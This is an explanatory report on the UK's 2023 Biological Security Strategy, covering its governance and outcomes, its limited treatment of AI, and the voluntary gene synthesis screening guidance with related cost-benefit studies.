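# The UK Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 and its treatment of AI

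## What the strategy is and how it works

The UK Biological Security Strategy is the British government's plan for protecting the country against biological harm: epidemics in people, diseases of livestock and crops, invasive species, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other government departments, published it on 12 June 2023 to cover the period to 2030. It replaced an earlier strategy of July 2018. The strategy describes AI as a strength of British bioscience and also, combined with robotics and automation, as a source of new risk. Most of the arrangements it sets out do not depend on AI.

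"Biological security" has no single agreed meaning. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) defines it in a footnote as protecting the UK and its interests from biological risks, whether they arise naturally, through an accidental release or through a deliberate attack. The risks may affect humans, animals, plants or the wider environment.

### A command paper

The strategy is Command Paper 858. A command paper is a document that a minister presents to Parliament under the traditional formula "by Command of His Majesty", usually to put government policy formally on the record. The strategy is not law and creates no legal duties. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, laid it before Parliament on the day it was published.

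The strategy is binding only politically. A department that neglects its part must answer to ministers and parliamentary committees, but a university or DNA manufacturer that ignores the strategy breaks no law. A new government could drop it without a vote. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published the strategy, and Keir Starmer's Labour government has kept it and issued two reports on its implementation.

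### Why the government replaced the 2018 strategy

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2018) was the first attempt to bring all of this work together. In it, ministers conceded that departments had not always coordinated well and had sometimes neglected the international side. COVID-19 emerged less than two years later. By June 2023 the government counted more than 200,000 deaths in the UK and close to seven million worldwide, and it put the lifetime cost of its pandemic spending at £376 billion. Ebola and mpox had also caused international public health emergencies since 2018, and a large outbreak of avian influenza was ongoing.

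A second push came from the Integrated Review, the government's survey of security, defence, development and foreign policy, published in March 2021 and updated in 2023. The Integrated Review judged it likely that a terrorist group would carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030, and called for a refresh of the 2018 strategy. That forecast covers four kinds of weapon together, so it is weaker evidence about biological attack than it may seem.

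The government's view of risk changed between 2018 and 2023. In 2018, ministers called a deliberate biological attack on the UK unlikely, and their definition of biological security described accidental release as the "less likely event". The 2023 definition omits that qualifier, and the surrounding text treats both accidents and misuse as growing dangers.

The 2023 strategy keeps the four headings under which the government arranged its work in 2018, with the same wording. In *2023 UK Biological Security Strategy*, a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Dowden (2023) said that the government was updating the old framework rather than trying to reinvent it. The improvement he claimed was greater clarity about who was in charge.

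Under the 2018 strategy, no minister had all of biological security as a named responsibility. Three ministers signed its foreword, one each from the Home Office, the health department and the environment department. *Protecting against future pandemics through partnership*, a briefing from the trade body ADS, describes responsibility under that strategy as split between three ministers. This simplifies a little, since a cross-departmental board was to report to the National Security Council through the security minister alone.

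### The 2030 vision and the three sources of risk

The government's stated vision is that by 2030 the UK will be "resilient to a spectrum of biological threats" and a world leader in responsible innovation, meaning developing bioscience in ways that guard against accident and misuse. This vision combines security with economic growth, as does the rest of the text. Ministers wanted protection from biotechnology's dangers and a larger biotechnology industry, and they presented the two aims as compatible.

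The risks come from three sources:

- **Natural outbreaks.** The government saw a reasonable likelihood of another serious pandemic soon, possibly within a decade. It also counted drug-resistant infections here, which it held responsible for about 7,600 deaths a year in the UK, along with animal and plant disease. The foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001 cost the public sector £3 billion and the private sector another £5 billion.
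- **Accidental release.** More laboratories around the world have become able to handle the most dangerous pathogens since COVID-19 began, partly because governments put money into pandemic research. More laboratories and more staff mean more chances for something to escape.
- **Deliberate misuse.** Information spreads online and the number of people able to perform high-risk experiments keeps growing. The government's example of what sequence data makes possible is horsepox, an extinct virus that researchers recreated.

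Most of the strategy is about natural disease. Its passages on AI and DNA synthesis mainly concern accidental releases and deliberate attacks, with which the government has much less experience.

### Pillars, outcomes and commitments

The strategy divides its work into four pillars. These contain 15 numbered outcomes that the government wants to achieve by 2030, and a chart names a lead body for each outcome.

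| Pillar | Purpose | Outcomes | Example | Lead body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Know the risks the UK faces now and may face later | 1–4 | Outcome 1: a real-time "Biothreats Radar" | Cabinet Office |
| Prevent | Stop risks from emerging or from reaching the UK | 5–8 | Outcome 5: world leadership in responsible innovation | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| Detect | Find and identify a threat early and reliably | 9–11 | Outcome 9: a national biosurveillance network | UK Health Security Agency |
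| Respond | Limit the damage and return to normal life quickly | 12–15 | Outcome 15: the ability to clean up a contaminated area | Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs |

Most of the strategy's 15 outcomes have a single lead. The Cabinet Office leads on four. The UK Health Security Agency, the public health body that grew out of the pandemic response, leads on another four, though it shares the one on developing vaccines and treatments with the health department. Three departments lead on outcome 7, which covers the spread of infectious diseases, pests and invasive species, and this makes it harder to say who would be responsible for a failure. Outcome 6, on keeping biological weapons out of the hands of states and terrorists, is led by the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a joint unit of the trade, foreign and defence departments.

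Outsiders could also check some of the outcomes much more easily than others. They could find out whether a surveillance network exists, but "world leader in responsible innovation" is a claim about reputation that the government could probably defend under most circumstances.

Three "strategic enablers" apply across all four pillars: governance and leadership, the science base together with the health and life sciences industry, and international leadership. The 2018 strategy had two cross-cutting themes, scientific capability and commercial opportunity. The 2023 strategy combines them in the enabler on science and industry and adds governance and international leadership as new headings.

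Below the outcomes, the government lists its commitments as short, medium or long term. The published summary has 46: 16 short-term, 15 medium-term and 15 long-term. The headings don't specify years. Ministers first gave a date for finishing the medium-term commitments, 2028, in the second implementation report, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

The government would, for example, build up microbial forensics, the science of working out where a germ came from and whether someone engineered it, in three stages. In the short term it would audit the country's laboratories and plan how to strengthen them. It would then develop the capability further in the medium term and sustain it in the long term.

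Many of the strategy's commitments are to "scope", "continue" or "develop a roadmap". A department can honour a promise to scope something without building it, so counting completed commitments tends to overstate progress.

The strategy also sits above several narrower plans, such as the national action plan on antimicrobial resistance and the plant biosecurity strategy for Great Britain, which keep their own targets and managers. Much of what the government counts as delivery under the 2023 strategy is work departments were already doing under these plans.

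### Who answers for it

The lead minister is the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office whose title nominally concerns the management of a royal estate. This minister chairs meetings of ministers from across government, sets direction on the Prime Minister's behalf and deals with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which control much of their own health and agriculture.

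The lead minister must also report to Parliament every year on progress. Like everything else in a command paper, this duty is only a government promise. Dowden repeated it in his letter, and *UK Biological Security Strategy 2023* (Dowden, 2023), the written statement that accompanied publication, listed it among the key commitments.

In the foreword, Dowden had promised a "dedicated minister". When an MP asked in November 2023 when that minister would be appointed, Burghart (2023), in *Disease Control*, answered for the Cabinet Office that the Deputy Prime Minister already held the role. The "dedicated" minister is therefore a named minister who also has many other responsibilities. The post has changed hands several times since. Pat McFadden signed the foreword to the first implementation report in July 2025, and Darren Jones signed the foreword to the second, published on 14 July 2026.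 Six days later, Jones left the government and Louise Haigh took over, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026).

With that much turnover at the top, continuity depends on officials. The most important is the senior responsible officer, who answers for the programme as a whole. The strategy's governance chart gives this role to the Deputy National Security Adviser, which places biological security, including pandemics and crop disease, inside the national security system. The officer is accountable to the lead minister, reports to the cabinet committee on national security, and appoints one official to oversee each pillar. Departments report to the officer through an implementation group. Directors general, who rank just below the head of a department, now attend this group every quarter.

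Two bodies support the officer. A coordination unit in the Cabinet Office, which ministers have also called a task force, acts as secretariat, tracks progress and runs some cross-cutting work, such as the programme of exercises. A subgroup of departmental chief scientific advisers gives expert advice on chemical, biological and radiological security. Under the 2023 plan, the subgroup would also convene an external advisory board of scientists, innovators and investors to challenge the officer and the minister.

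The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, singled out the strategy's formal leadership and accountability structures for praise in a joint response.

However, much of the activity stays within departments' existing portfolios, as the UK Government acknowledged in the strategy. The lead minister can convene and press colleagues, but another secretary of state still runs the department that has to do the work. Departments' responsibilities can also change. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, combined the science and innovation briefs with business and trade, as reported in Civil Service World's *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet*. This directly affects DSIT, the lead body for Outcome 5.

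### One commitment from page to official

Outcome 1, for example, calls for a Biothreats Radar, a single, continuously updated picture of biological threats. Before 2023, separate expert committees monitored different threats, such as new respiratory viruses, infections that pass from animals to people, and plant pests. The plan was to combine their assessments with other data, have analysts and outside experts check the result, and give it to decision-makers across government. A worsening threat would trigger a review, leading to recommendations to ministers.

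In the short term, the strategy committed the government only to "scope" such a tool. The Cabinet Office leads on Outcome 1, and the job went to its National Situation Centre, a data and analysis unit that the government set up in 2021. Responsibility runs from the centre up to the official who oversees the Understand pillar, then to the Deputy National Security Adviser, and then to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who accounts for the result to Parliament.

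The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) describes a prototype of the Radar, which a dedicated central government team released to users in mid-May 2025. The prototype had an overview page of all monitored threats, pages for individual threats and pages on health system capacity. A year later, the UK Government reported that 14 departments and agencies were using the Radar and that officials had relied on it during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak.

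This is close to the easiest case for the system, because the Cabinet Office owns the outcome, houses the team that built the tool, hosts the coordination unit and employs the lead minister. Outcome 5 belongs to another department and depends on companies and universities changing how they work, so its chain of accountability is longer and weaker.

### The laws already in force

For compulsion the government has to rely on legislation that existed before the strategy:

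- The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 restricts the development and transfer of certain biological agents and toxins.
- The Genetically Modified Organisms Regulations 2014 require risk assessments for work with modified organisms, which the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, reviews.
- Export controls restrict the sending abroad of sensitive materials and of dual-use technology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.
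- The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers scrutinise business deals on security grounds, including deals in synthetic biology.

The strategy changed none of these. Ministers promised to work with academia and industry to keep existing measures under review and strengthen them "where necessary" without hindering innovation and growth.

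## What the 2023 text says about AI and responsible innovation

The UK's 2018 biological security strategy did not mention AI, as the Center for Global Development, an international development think tank, pointed out. The 2023 strategy mentions it in ten places, not counting references to other works, and mostly in positive terms.

### The ten passages

| Place | What the government wrote | Kind |
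|---|---|---|
| Fact box | Companies that rely on AI to discover drugs had 18 candidates in clinical trials by October 2022, up from none in 2020 | Benefit |
| Paragraph 12 | Britain's AI and life science sectors can develop market-leading detection systems, diagnostics, vaccines and treatments | Benefit |
| Business graphics | The UK has 24 AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion), with a combined value of $207 billion; 4.3% of its AI companies began in universities, against 0.03% of all companies | Benefit |
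| Case study | AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins | Benefit |
| Paragraph 45 | AI now has uses in drug discovery, customised medicine, gene editing and medical imaging | Benefit |
| Paragraph 47 | Robotics, machine learning and AI have opened the way to automated biology, and with it a new "cyberbiosecurity risk" | Risk |
| Paragraph 104 | Machine learning and computer-aided design create opportunities for new drugs and vaccines | Benefit |
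| Paragraph 119 | AI is among Britain's research strengths, which the government will support and grow | Benefit and commitment |
| Paragraph 135 | The government will address skills gaps in AI, among other fields | Commitment |
| Glossary | AI means computer systems that can perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence | Definition |

The figures on companies are evidence that Britain has a valuable AI industry, but they have little to do with biosecurity. The 18 drug candidates are still in clinical trials, so it is too early to know how many will work.

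In the strategy, the government used the word "responsible" to describe innovation in bioscience, and it explained what responsible AI development would involve only through the example of AlphaFold. The Center for Global Development was therefore generous in reading the strategy as a drive to make the UK a responsible AI hub.

### AlphaFold

A protein's function depends heavily on its three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold, built by the London company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), predicts that shape in minutes from the protein's amino acid sequence. DeepMind released the system openly and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put more than 200 million predicted structures online for anyone to use.

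As examples of AlphaFold's value to biosecurity, the government cited research on antibiotic-resistant bacteria and the search for proteins that new drugs could target. It illustrated the page with AlphaFold's predicted structure of a chikungunya virus protein. The G7 had highlighted this virus in its plan to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of a new threat.

Before the release, DeepMind voluntarily consulted more than 30 experts, in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights, about how to maximise the benefits and minimise the risks. This is the strategy's only description of an AI developer managing the risks of its own product. The government's account links to DeepMind's own, but does not cover what the experts advised, whether DeepMind changed anything as a result, or whether other developers should hold similar consultations. The case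 is some evidence that a well-resourced company will consult experts voluntarily, but it does not show whether companies with less money or less interest in the question would do so.

### The two paragraphs on risk

The government's warnings about new technology are in paragraphs 46 and 47. In the first, it writes of "new, potentially extreme risks". It says that more people now have the skills to do high-risk research at low cost, and that someone could misuse DNA synthesis (making DNA to order) to build new pathogens. Of the two paragraphs, only the second mentions AI, and it is a single sentence about cyberbiosecurity.

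The government did not define that term, even in the glossary. It generally means protecting the computers, data and networked machines that biology now depends on. An automated laboratory stores its designs as files and sends them to machines that carry out the work. An intruder on the network could therefore steal a genetic sequence, alter it, or run the equipment remotely.

The Stack, a technology news site, took examples from a paper that the government had cited, including unauthorised remote access to an automated biological manufacturing system and the irresponsible application of AI to biology. In its 2026 implementation report, the UK Government said that attackers could, for example, corrupt the data used to train biological AI models or tamper with laboratory hardware.

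In most of these cases the laboratory or the AI system is the target of the attack. A separate concern is that an AI model might help someone with harmful intentions, for instance by explaining a laboratory technique or designing a more dangerous protein. Paragraph 47 could cover this, since automation reduces the skill needed for an experiment, but the government did not state this explicitly.

The evidence was also rather old. The three papers the government cited for these two paragraphs date from 2018 and 2019, before the current generation of AI models. Its figures on AI drug discovery came from a 2022 report.

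### What the government promised on AI

Only two promises in the strategy mention AI, and both aim to expand the UK's AI capability. The government said it would support British research strengths, including AI. It also said it would build up a supply of people with biosecurity skills, modelled on its cyber security skills strategy, and listed AI among the subjects where it expected skills gaps.

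None of the 46 commitments in the published summary mentions AI or machine learning. One, a research package to strengthen "advanced analytics, modelling and simulation" in decision-making, might well involve AI as a tool for officials.

None of the strategy's commitments is aimed at AI models or the companies that develop them. The government did not ask developers to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, limit who can download them, or report what they can do. Chatbots and large language models do not appear in the document, although ChatGPT had been public for six months. AI is also absent from the Detect pillar, even though machine learning could plausibly help spot unusual outbreaks in health data. The closest the government came was a reference to "applied data science".

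Some of the broader commitments could still reach AI indirectly:

- A medium-term programme would reduce the risks from biodata, meaning biological data such as genome sequences that someone could misuse. Developers train biological AI models on data of this kind.
- The government would regularly update its export controls on dual-use biotechnology.
- Officials would forecast each year how long-term global trends might affect biological security.
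- The government would recommend changes to international controls on biological weapons to take account of new ways of making them.

These parts of the strategy allowed officials to address AI later without rewriting it. But the strategy gave AI developers who read it in June 2023 no reason to do anything differently.

### Outcome 5 and its indicators

The paragraphs on risk fall under Outcome 5, which calls for the UK to lead the world in responsible innovation and to shape international norms and standards. The glossary takes its definition of responsible innovation from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. Under this definition, innovators consider the wider effects of their work to avoid unintended harm, reduce barriers to the adoption of new research, and fully realise its social and economic benefits. Most of the definition concerns spreading innovation,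 and it covers only unintended harm, even though the UK Government presented Outcome 5 largely as a safeguard against misuse.

The government listed three indicators of success:

- British companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, can innovate and grow, and have forums, best practice and tools that help them do so responsibly.
- Investors see the UK as an attractive market for biotechnology and engineering biology, which is the design and commercial production of biological products with the tools of synthetic biology.
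- Other countries look to the UK as an example of best practice, so that it can speak with authority and shape regulations and standards.

A fourth item under the same heading is a trade policy. The government would propose innovation chapters in free trade agreements and argue for responsible innovation at the World Trade Organization.

The government set no baseline or target for any of the three indicators. Officials could measure parts of them using existing investment figures, surveys of small companies, and a count of the international standards that draw on British ones.

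A bigger problem is that none of the indicators measures safety. The second would improve if investment rose, even if laboratories became more careless. Officials need some indirect measure, because deliberate misuse is so rare that they would learn almost nothing from yearly counts of attacks. The share of DNA orders that suppliers screen would have been one candidate.

The government relied mainly on dialogue and professional norms to reach the outcome. It would set up a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council to hold a permanent dialogue with industry. It would also promote codes of conduct and the Trusted Research guidance from the National Protective Security Authority, a government security adviser, on how universities and companies can protect their work.

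The government would also keep working with UKRI and other public funders so that they consider security when they award grants. It would work with journal editors, publishers and preprint sites, which post papers before peer review, to try to reduce "information hazards" (findings that could help someone cause harm). It would agree "security-conscious ways of working" with industry and academia. These could include incentives for screening DNA orders.

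Universities already had some help managing security risks. The Research Collaboration Advice Team supports them, and the Academic Technology Approval Scheme vets some foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects.

Checks by funders and journals suit university projects, because someone can raise a concern when a researcher applies for a grant or submits a paper. These checks work less well for AI developers, since a company can train a biological model with its own money and post it online without going through either check.

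### From leadership council to advisory panel

The science minister, George Freeman, chaired the council's first meeting on 14 September 2023. AI had a clearer place in the council's work than in the strategy. According to the UK Government's *First meeting of UK science champions to cement UK leadership*, members would help ministers and officials understand how people were using AI and new techniques for engineering DNA, what risks these posed, and how to reduce them in a "practical and proportional way".

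The UK Government's *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council* lists 19 members besides the minister. Eight came from companies, including GSK, AstraZeneca and Oxford Nanopore, and a ninth ran the biotechnology industry's trade body. Google DeepMind, which sent a public policy researcher, was the only major AI developer represented. Three members, Cassidy Nelson, Lalitha Sundaram and Piers Millett, had helped write the joint response to the strategy from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The council therefore included some of the government's critics. About half of its advice on governance came from people whose businesses new rules might affect.

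On 9 January 2025 the government renamed the council the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. The new name is more accurate, since the body only ever gave advice. Its chair by then was Lord Vallance, the science minister, who had been the government's chief scientific adviser during COVID-19. By July 2025 the panel had met six times in 22 months, slightly less often than the quarterly schedule the UK Government described. With its help, DSIT had settled on five policy priorities:

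- gene synthesis screening
- the convergence of engineering biology with emerging technologies such as AI and automation, including cyberbiosecurity
- a culture of safe innovation
- the security of biodata
- horizon scanning, or looking out for risks that are still some way off

Within two years, AI had become a named priority, though it shared a broad heading with other topics. The most concrete result of the panel's advice by then was DSIT's voluntary guidance on gene synthesis screening.

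A second cohort of outside experts joined in the year to July 2026. The government's implementation report of 14 July still named Vallance as chair. Six days later he stepped down as science minister for personal reasons, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance quits as science minister* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026) describes the closure of DSIT in that month's reorganisation of departments. Vallance then became chair of the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, which the Cabinet Office announced on 24 July in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

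Science ministers have chaired the panel in the past, so the role would ordinarily pass to Chris McDonald, who became science minister on 21 July in the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. His official profile, the UK Government's *Chris McDonald MP* (2025, since updated), lists engineering biology among his responsibilities.

### The two centres' criticism and the government's case

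In the week the strategy came out, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) responded warmly on behalf of the two centres in *Response to the UK Government’s refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*. They welcomed the new lines of accountability, the council, the ambition to lead internationally on responsible innovation, and the plan to make biosecurity part of everyday work in the life sciences.

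Their main criticism of Outcome 5 was its "limited detail" on how the government would find robust regulatory practices at home, which they thought it needed before it could champion responsible innovation abroad. They suggested adding, for example, a formal commitment to pursue options for regulating DNA screening. They also asked for milestones and measurable targets for every outcome, preferably by September 2023. They could not tell whether the £1.5 billion a year that ministers had advertised for the strategy was new money.

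In their response, Rose and colleagues mentioned AI only once, in brackets, as an example of how quickly technology was changing. None of their four main recommendations, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also published as a summary, is about AI. If specialists who had advised on the strategy did not object to the lack of commitments on AI models, it is hard to blame ministers much for the omission. By September, Sophie Rose, the response's lead author, was giving AI more weight. In a comment for the council's launch, she called responsible innovation "particularly crucial" while the life sciences and AI were both advancing so fast.

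The government argues for light-touch regulation on the grounds that biotechnology also supplies the vaccines, diagnostics and detection systems that defend against biological threats. On this view, rules that hold the industry back harm security as well as growth. Ministers were particularly concerned about what responsible innovation costs small companies, and wanted "proportionate, practical solutions", such as better screening tools, to make it cheaper.

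In a policy paper on engineering biology, the UK Government (2025) argued that regulations and standards can themselves support innovation, partly by giving assurance that products are safe and of good quality. Freeman wanted Britain to "set the pace globally" on how countries govern the field. As the two centres argued, this is hard to do without rules or standards of one's own to point to.

Rose and colleagues also asked for proportionate measures. The disagreement was over whether the government should commit to pursuing regulation before it had worked out the details. Agreeing on proportionality doesn't settle that question, because the government had called the risks potentially extreme, and a proportionate response to an extreme risk might be strict. The government published no estimate of how likely misuse was or what particular rules would cost, so ministers could have defended almost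 any level of regulation as proportionate.

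## Gene synthesis screening: from a suggestion to voluntary guidance

The strategy's most concrete idea for preventing misuse was to screen orders for synthetic DNA. In 2023 the government wrote that the working practices it hoped to agree with industry and academia "could include" incentives for screening sequences and customers, and requirements for benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make their own DNA, but it did not commit to either measure. Sixteen months later it issued official but voluntary screening guidance for suppliers, and in December 2026 it was still considering whether to make it law.

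### Why check at the point of synthesis

A biologist who needs a gene can often order it from a company instead of extracting it from an organism. She sends the sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule and posts it to her. The product is synthetic nucleic acid, meaning DNA or RNA made outside living cells. Gene synthesis screening means checking who is ordering it and whether the sequence is dangerous.

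A design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone turns it into physical material. Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security non-profit, describes obtaining synthetic DNA as the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls synthetic DNA the best available chokepoint. Almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it, and a small number of companies and countries supply most of the complex orders.

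AI strengthens the case for screening gene synthesis orders. A supplier can check a sequence without knowing whether a person or an AI model designed it, so the government can reduce some of the risk from AI without regulating AI developers. DSIT mentions the link to AI in one sentence of its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), warning that easier access to synthetic nucleic acid, together with AI and more widespread expertise, "may exacerbate the risks of engineering biology".

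AI can also make the checks less reliable. WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026) describes a 2025 paper in *Science* in which researchers found suppliers' software did not reliably catch some proteins redesigned by AI tools. The researchers also wrote patches that improved detection. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, concluded that other controls were needed for cases that screening misses, and that AI companies would have to "step up". Leaders of those companies have sensibly backed DNA screening, though it is also the control that burdens them least.

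### What the guidance asks for

The guidance began with a workshop in October 2023. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience ran it for DSIT, with participants from universities, government and companies, according to Nelson and Rose's *Report launch*. The centre recommended starting with guidance, shared infrastructure and best practice, followed by a legal requirement to screen. The advisory panel also recommended guidance, and DSIT published it on 8 October 2024.

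The guidance applies to everyone in the UK who makes, sells, buys or uses synthetic nucleic acid, including resellers and the manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers. DSIT describes its recommendations as "expected standards of responsible practice", but there is no penalty for ignoring them.

A supplier should record the customer's name and address, the person authorised to buy on an institution's behalf, and the purpose of the order. It should also ask for at least one further piece of evidence, such as a publication history, the name of the institution's biosafety officer or a VAT number. It should keep this information for repeat orders and ask the customer to update it at least every 18 months.

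**The sequence.** Suppliers should screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more (nucleotides are the individual "letters" of DNA and RNA). They are looking for sequences of concern, which DSIT defines as sequences known to contribute to an organism's ability to cause disease or to a toxin's effect. In practice this means a sequence whose closest match is to something on one of four UK lists:

- the pathogens and toxins in Schedule 5 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001
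- the two higher-risk groups of animal pathogens under the Specified Animal Pathogens Orders
- the two highest hazard groups on the workplace safety regulator's list of biological agents
- the human and animal pathogens and toxins subject to export controls

DSIT's definition excludes sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism or toxin. Harmful and harmless organisms share a lot of DNA, so without this exception suppliers would spend much of their time on false alarms. However, the definition relies on lists of organisms and toxins that regulators already know about, so it works better for copies of existing pathogens than for new designs, which AI is likely to make more common.

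When a supplier finds a sequence of concern, it should tell the customer and check that the order is legitimate. For material on Schedule 5, it should ask for proof that the customer has notified the Home Office. For genetic material that could be used to produce a higher-risk animal pathogen, it should ask for proof of a licence from the Health and Safety Executive.

DSIT lists signs of a suspicious order, such as a customer who can't explain it plausibly, refuses to prove their identity or insists on an odd method of payment. A supplier that notices such a sign should ask more questions. If the answers don't settle its concerns, it should refuse the order and contact the Metropolitan Police.

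Under the guidance, suppliers should keep customer information for at least three years. For orders containing sequences of concern, they should also record how they screened each order, what they decided and why, even if they turned it down. Users should keep records of such orders for the same period, and of any transfers to other people.

A laboratory with its own benchtop synthesiser doesn't need to order from a supplier, so DSIT applies checks to the sale of the machine and its use. It asks manufacturers to sell only to buyers they have verified, build in software that screens sequences and confirms who is using the machine, and keep track of machines that change hands. If a machine runs only on the manufacturer's own chemicals, the manufacturer should also check whoever buys them. This extends the checks to people who bought their machines before October 2024.

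In the strategy, ministers suggested incentives for screening and "requirements" for benchtop machines, but the guidance contains neither. The closest thing to an incentive is a recommendation that suppliers who follow the guidance say so on their websites, which might win them some customers.

DSIT also acknowledged that existing screening methods have technical weaknesses. It asked universities, companies and think tanks to work on more accurate methods, a secure shared database of dangerous sequences, and a way to identify pathogen sequences that are harmless enough to ignore.

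### What the law already requires

Although the guidance is voluntary, some of the duties it describes are legal ones.

| Stage | Required by law | Only advised |
|---|---|---|
| Before ordering | Users notify the Home Office before keeping or using Schedule 5 material, and get a licence before possessing specified animal pathogens | Users tell the supplier in advance about sequences of concern |
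| Taking the order | No general duty to screen | Suppliers check the customer and the sequence, and ask for proof of notification or licence |
| Laboratory work | Employers assess and control the risks of hazardous substances; genetic modification needs the Health and Safety Executive's permission | Users record transfers of sequences of concern |
| Sending abroad | Exporters obtain a licence for controlled items | – |
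| Suspicious orders | Nobody may develop or acquire a biological weapon | Suppliers refuse the order and contact the police |
| Benchtop machines | Users notify the Home Office before making Schedule 5 sequences | Manufacturers verify buyers and build in screening |

Offences under the relevant part of the 2001 Act carry up to five years in prison, and those under the Biological Weapons Act 1974 carry up to life. These penalties fall mostly on the person who holds or uses the material. A supplier that makes regulated material in Britain presumably also holds it for a while, and so has duties of its own, but no law requires it to check whether the material it makes is regulated.

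DSIT writes in the guidance that a supplier "must" ask a customer for proof of notification, but the guidance is voluntary, so the word has no legal force of its own.

### An ordinary order

Suppose a university group is developing a vaccine against a virus on Schedule 5. It orders the gene for one of the virus's surface proteins, a fragment about 1,500 nucleotides long, so that the vaccine can train the immune system to recognise the protein without exposing anyone to the virus.

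The supplier confirms that the university exists, that the person ordering may buy on its behalf, and that the group has published on vaccines. Its software compares the fragment with known sequences and finds that the closest match is the regulated virus. A member of staff tells the group that the order contains a sequence of concern, asks what the fragment is for, and requests proof that the university has notified the Home Office. If the university already works with the virus, its biosafety officer should have the paperwork. The supplier then makes the fragment, ships it and files the record.

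The group may not have needed to notify anyone about this fragment. Schedule 5 covers genetic material that can encode an infectious form of a listed organism, or that makes another organism more dangerous to people, and the gene for a single surface protein might do neither. The guidance is broader than the law here, so the supplier should still follow up, and a credible explanation from the group should be enough.

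For an established laboratory, all this probably means a few emails and perhaps a short delay. A new company with no publications or biosafety officer would find it harder to prove it is legitimate, even if its work is just as respectable.

### Whether suppliers follow it

The government commissioned RAND Europe, a non-profit research institute, to survey UK-based suppliers and users about gene synthesis screening. The questionnaire asked what screening they do, what stops them and what would help. The voluntary survey took about 20 minutes and closed on 30 January 2026. RAND Europe promised that it would anonymise the answers, that DSIT would not see individual data, and that nobody would suffer for admitting to little or no screening.

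Those promises should have made people more candid. But suppliers that screen carefully are more likely to answer a survey about screening than those that don't, so the results may well overstate uptake. The survey also covered only the UK, although British laboratories can buy from abroad.

In its July 2026 implementation report, the UK Government confirmed that it had surveyed stakeholders and said the findings would inform updates to its approach. It gave no figure for uptake, so outsiders can't tell whether the guidance has changed what suppliers do or has mainly described what careful suppliers were already doing.

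### The cost-benefit analyses

In December 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening for the UK*. Cassidy Nelson co-wrote the annexes, according to a publications list kept by Twist Bioscience, an American DNA manufacturer. She had signed the 2023 response that asked ministers to commit to pursuing regulation. The analysis comes from an organisation that already favoured a legal requirement, though this doesn't make it wrong.

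The government has not endorsed the analysis. When a peer asked for ministers' assessment, Lord Vallance replied on 11 February 2026 that the centre had presented its work to DSIT and members of the advisory panel in January, and that DSIT was still monitoring uptake of the guidance and assessing its impact. He did not comment on the centre's findings. Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) reproduces his answer.

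A similar study of the EU shows how such an analysis works. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three policies over ten years:

| Policy | How it works | Average net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | A non-binding code of conduct | €193 million |
| Conditional | Researchers with EU grants must buy from suppliers that screen | €1.1 billion |
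| Mandatory | The law binds suppliers and professional users | €4.6 billion |

RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening would return about €6 for every €1 of cost. The costs include the checks themselves, at an assumed €100 for each flagged order, and legitimate research that scientists delay, change, abandon or move abroad. The benefits are the accidents and attacks that screening prevents. No one has good data on how often these would otherwise occur, so the totals are much less certain than they look. RAND Europe warns that the results are also sensitive to its assumptions about how well screening works and how many suppliers comply. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, helped fund the study.

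The ranking of the three policies is more believable than the totals. In the model, mandatory screening is about 24 times better than voluntary screening because risk falls disproportionately as coverage approaches 100%. If a few suppliers don't screen, a person with bad intentions needs to find only one of them. IFP estimates that a meaningful reduction in risk would require only about 80% of commercial suppliers to screen.

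Britain's present policy resembles the weakest of the three. The EU figures don't apply directly to Britain, though, because part of the EU's gain would come from removing differences between member states.

### Should screening be compulsory?

Supporters of a law argue that screening benefits the public, while the supplier bears the cost and may deliver more slowly. A competitor that skips the checks can be cheaper and faster. Voluntary guidance therefore works best on companies that were already inclined to screen, the ones that worry the government least. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory screening would remove this competitive disadvantage and probably make screening more cost-effective through economies of scale.

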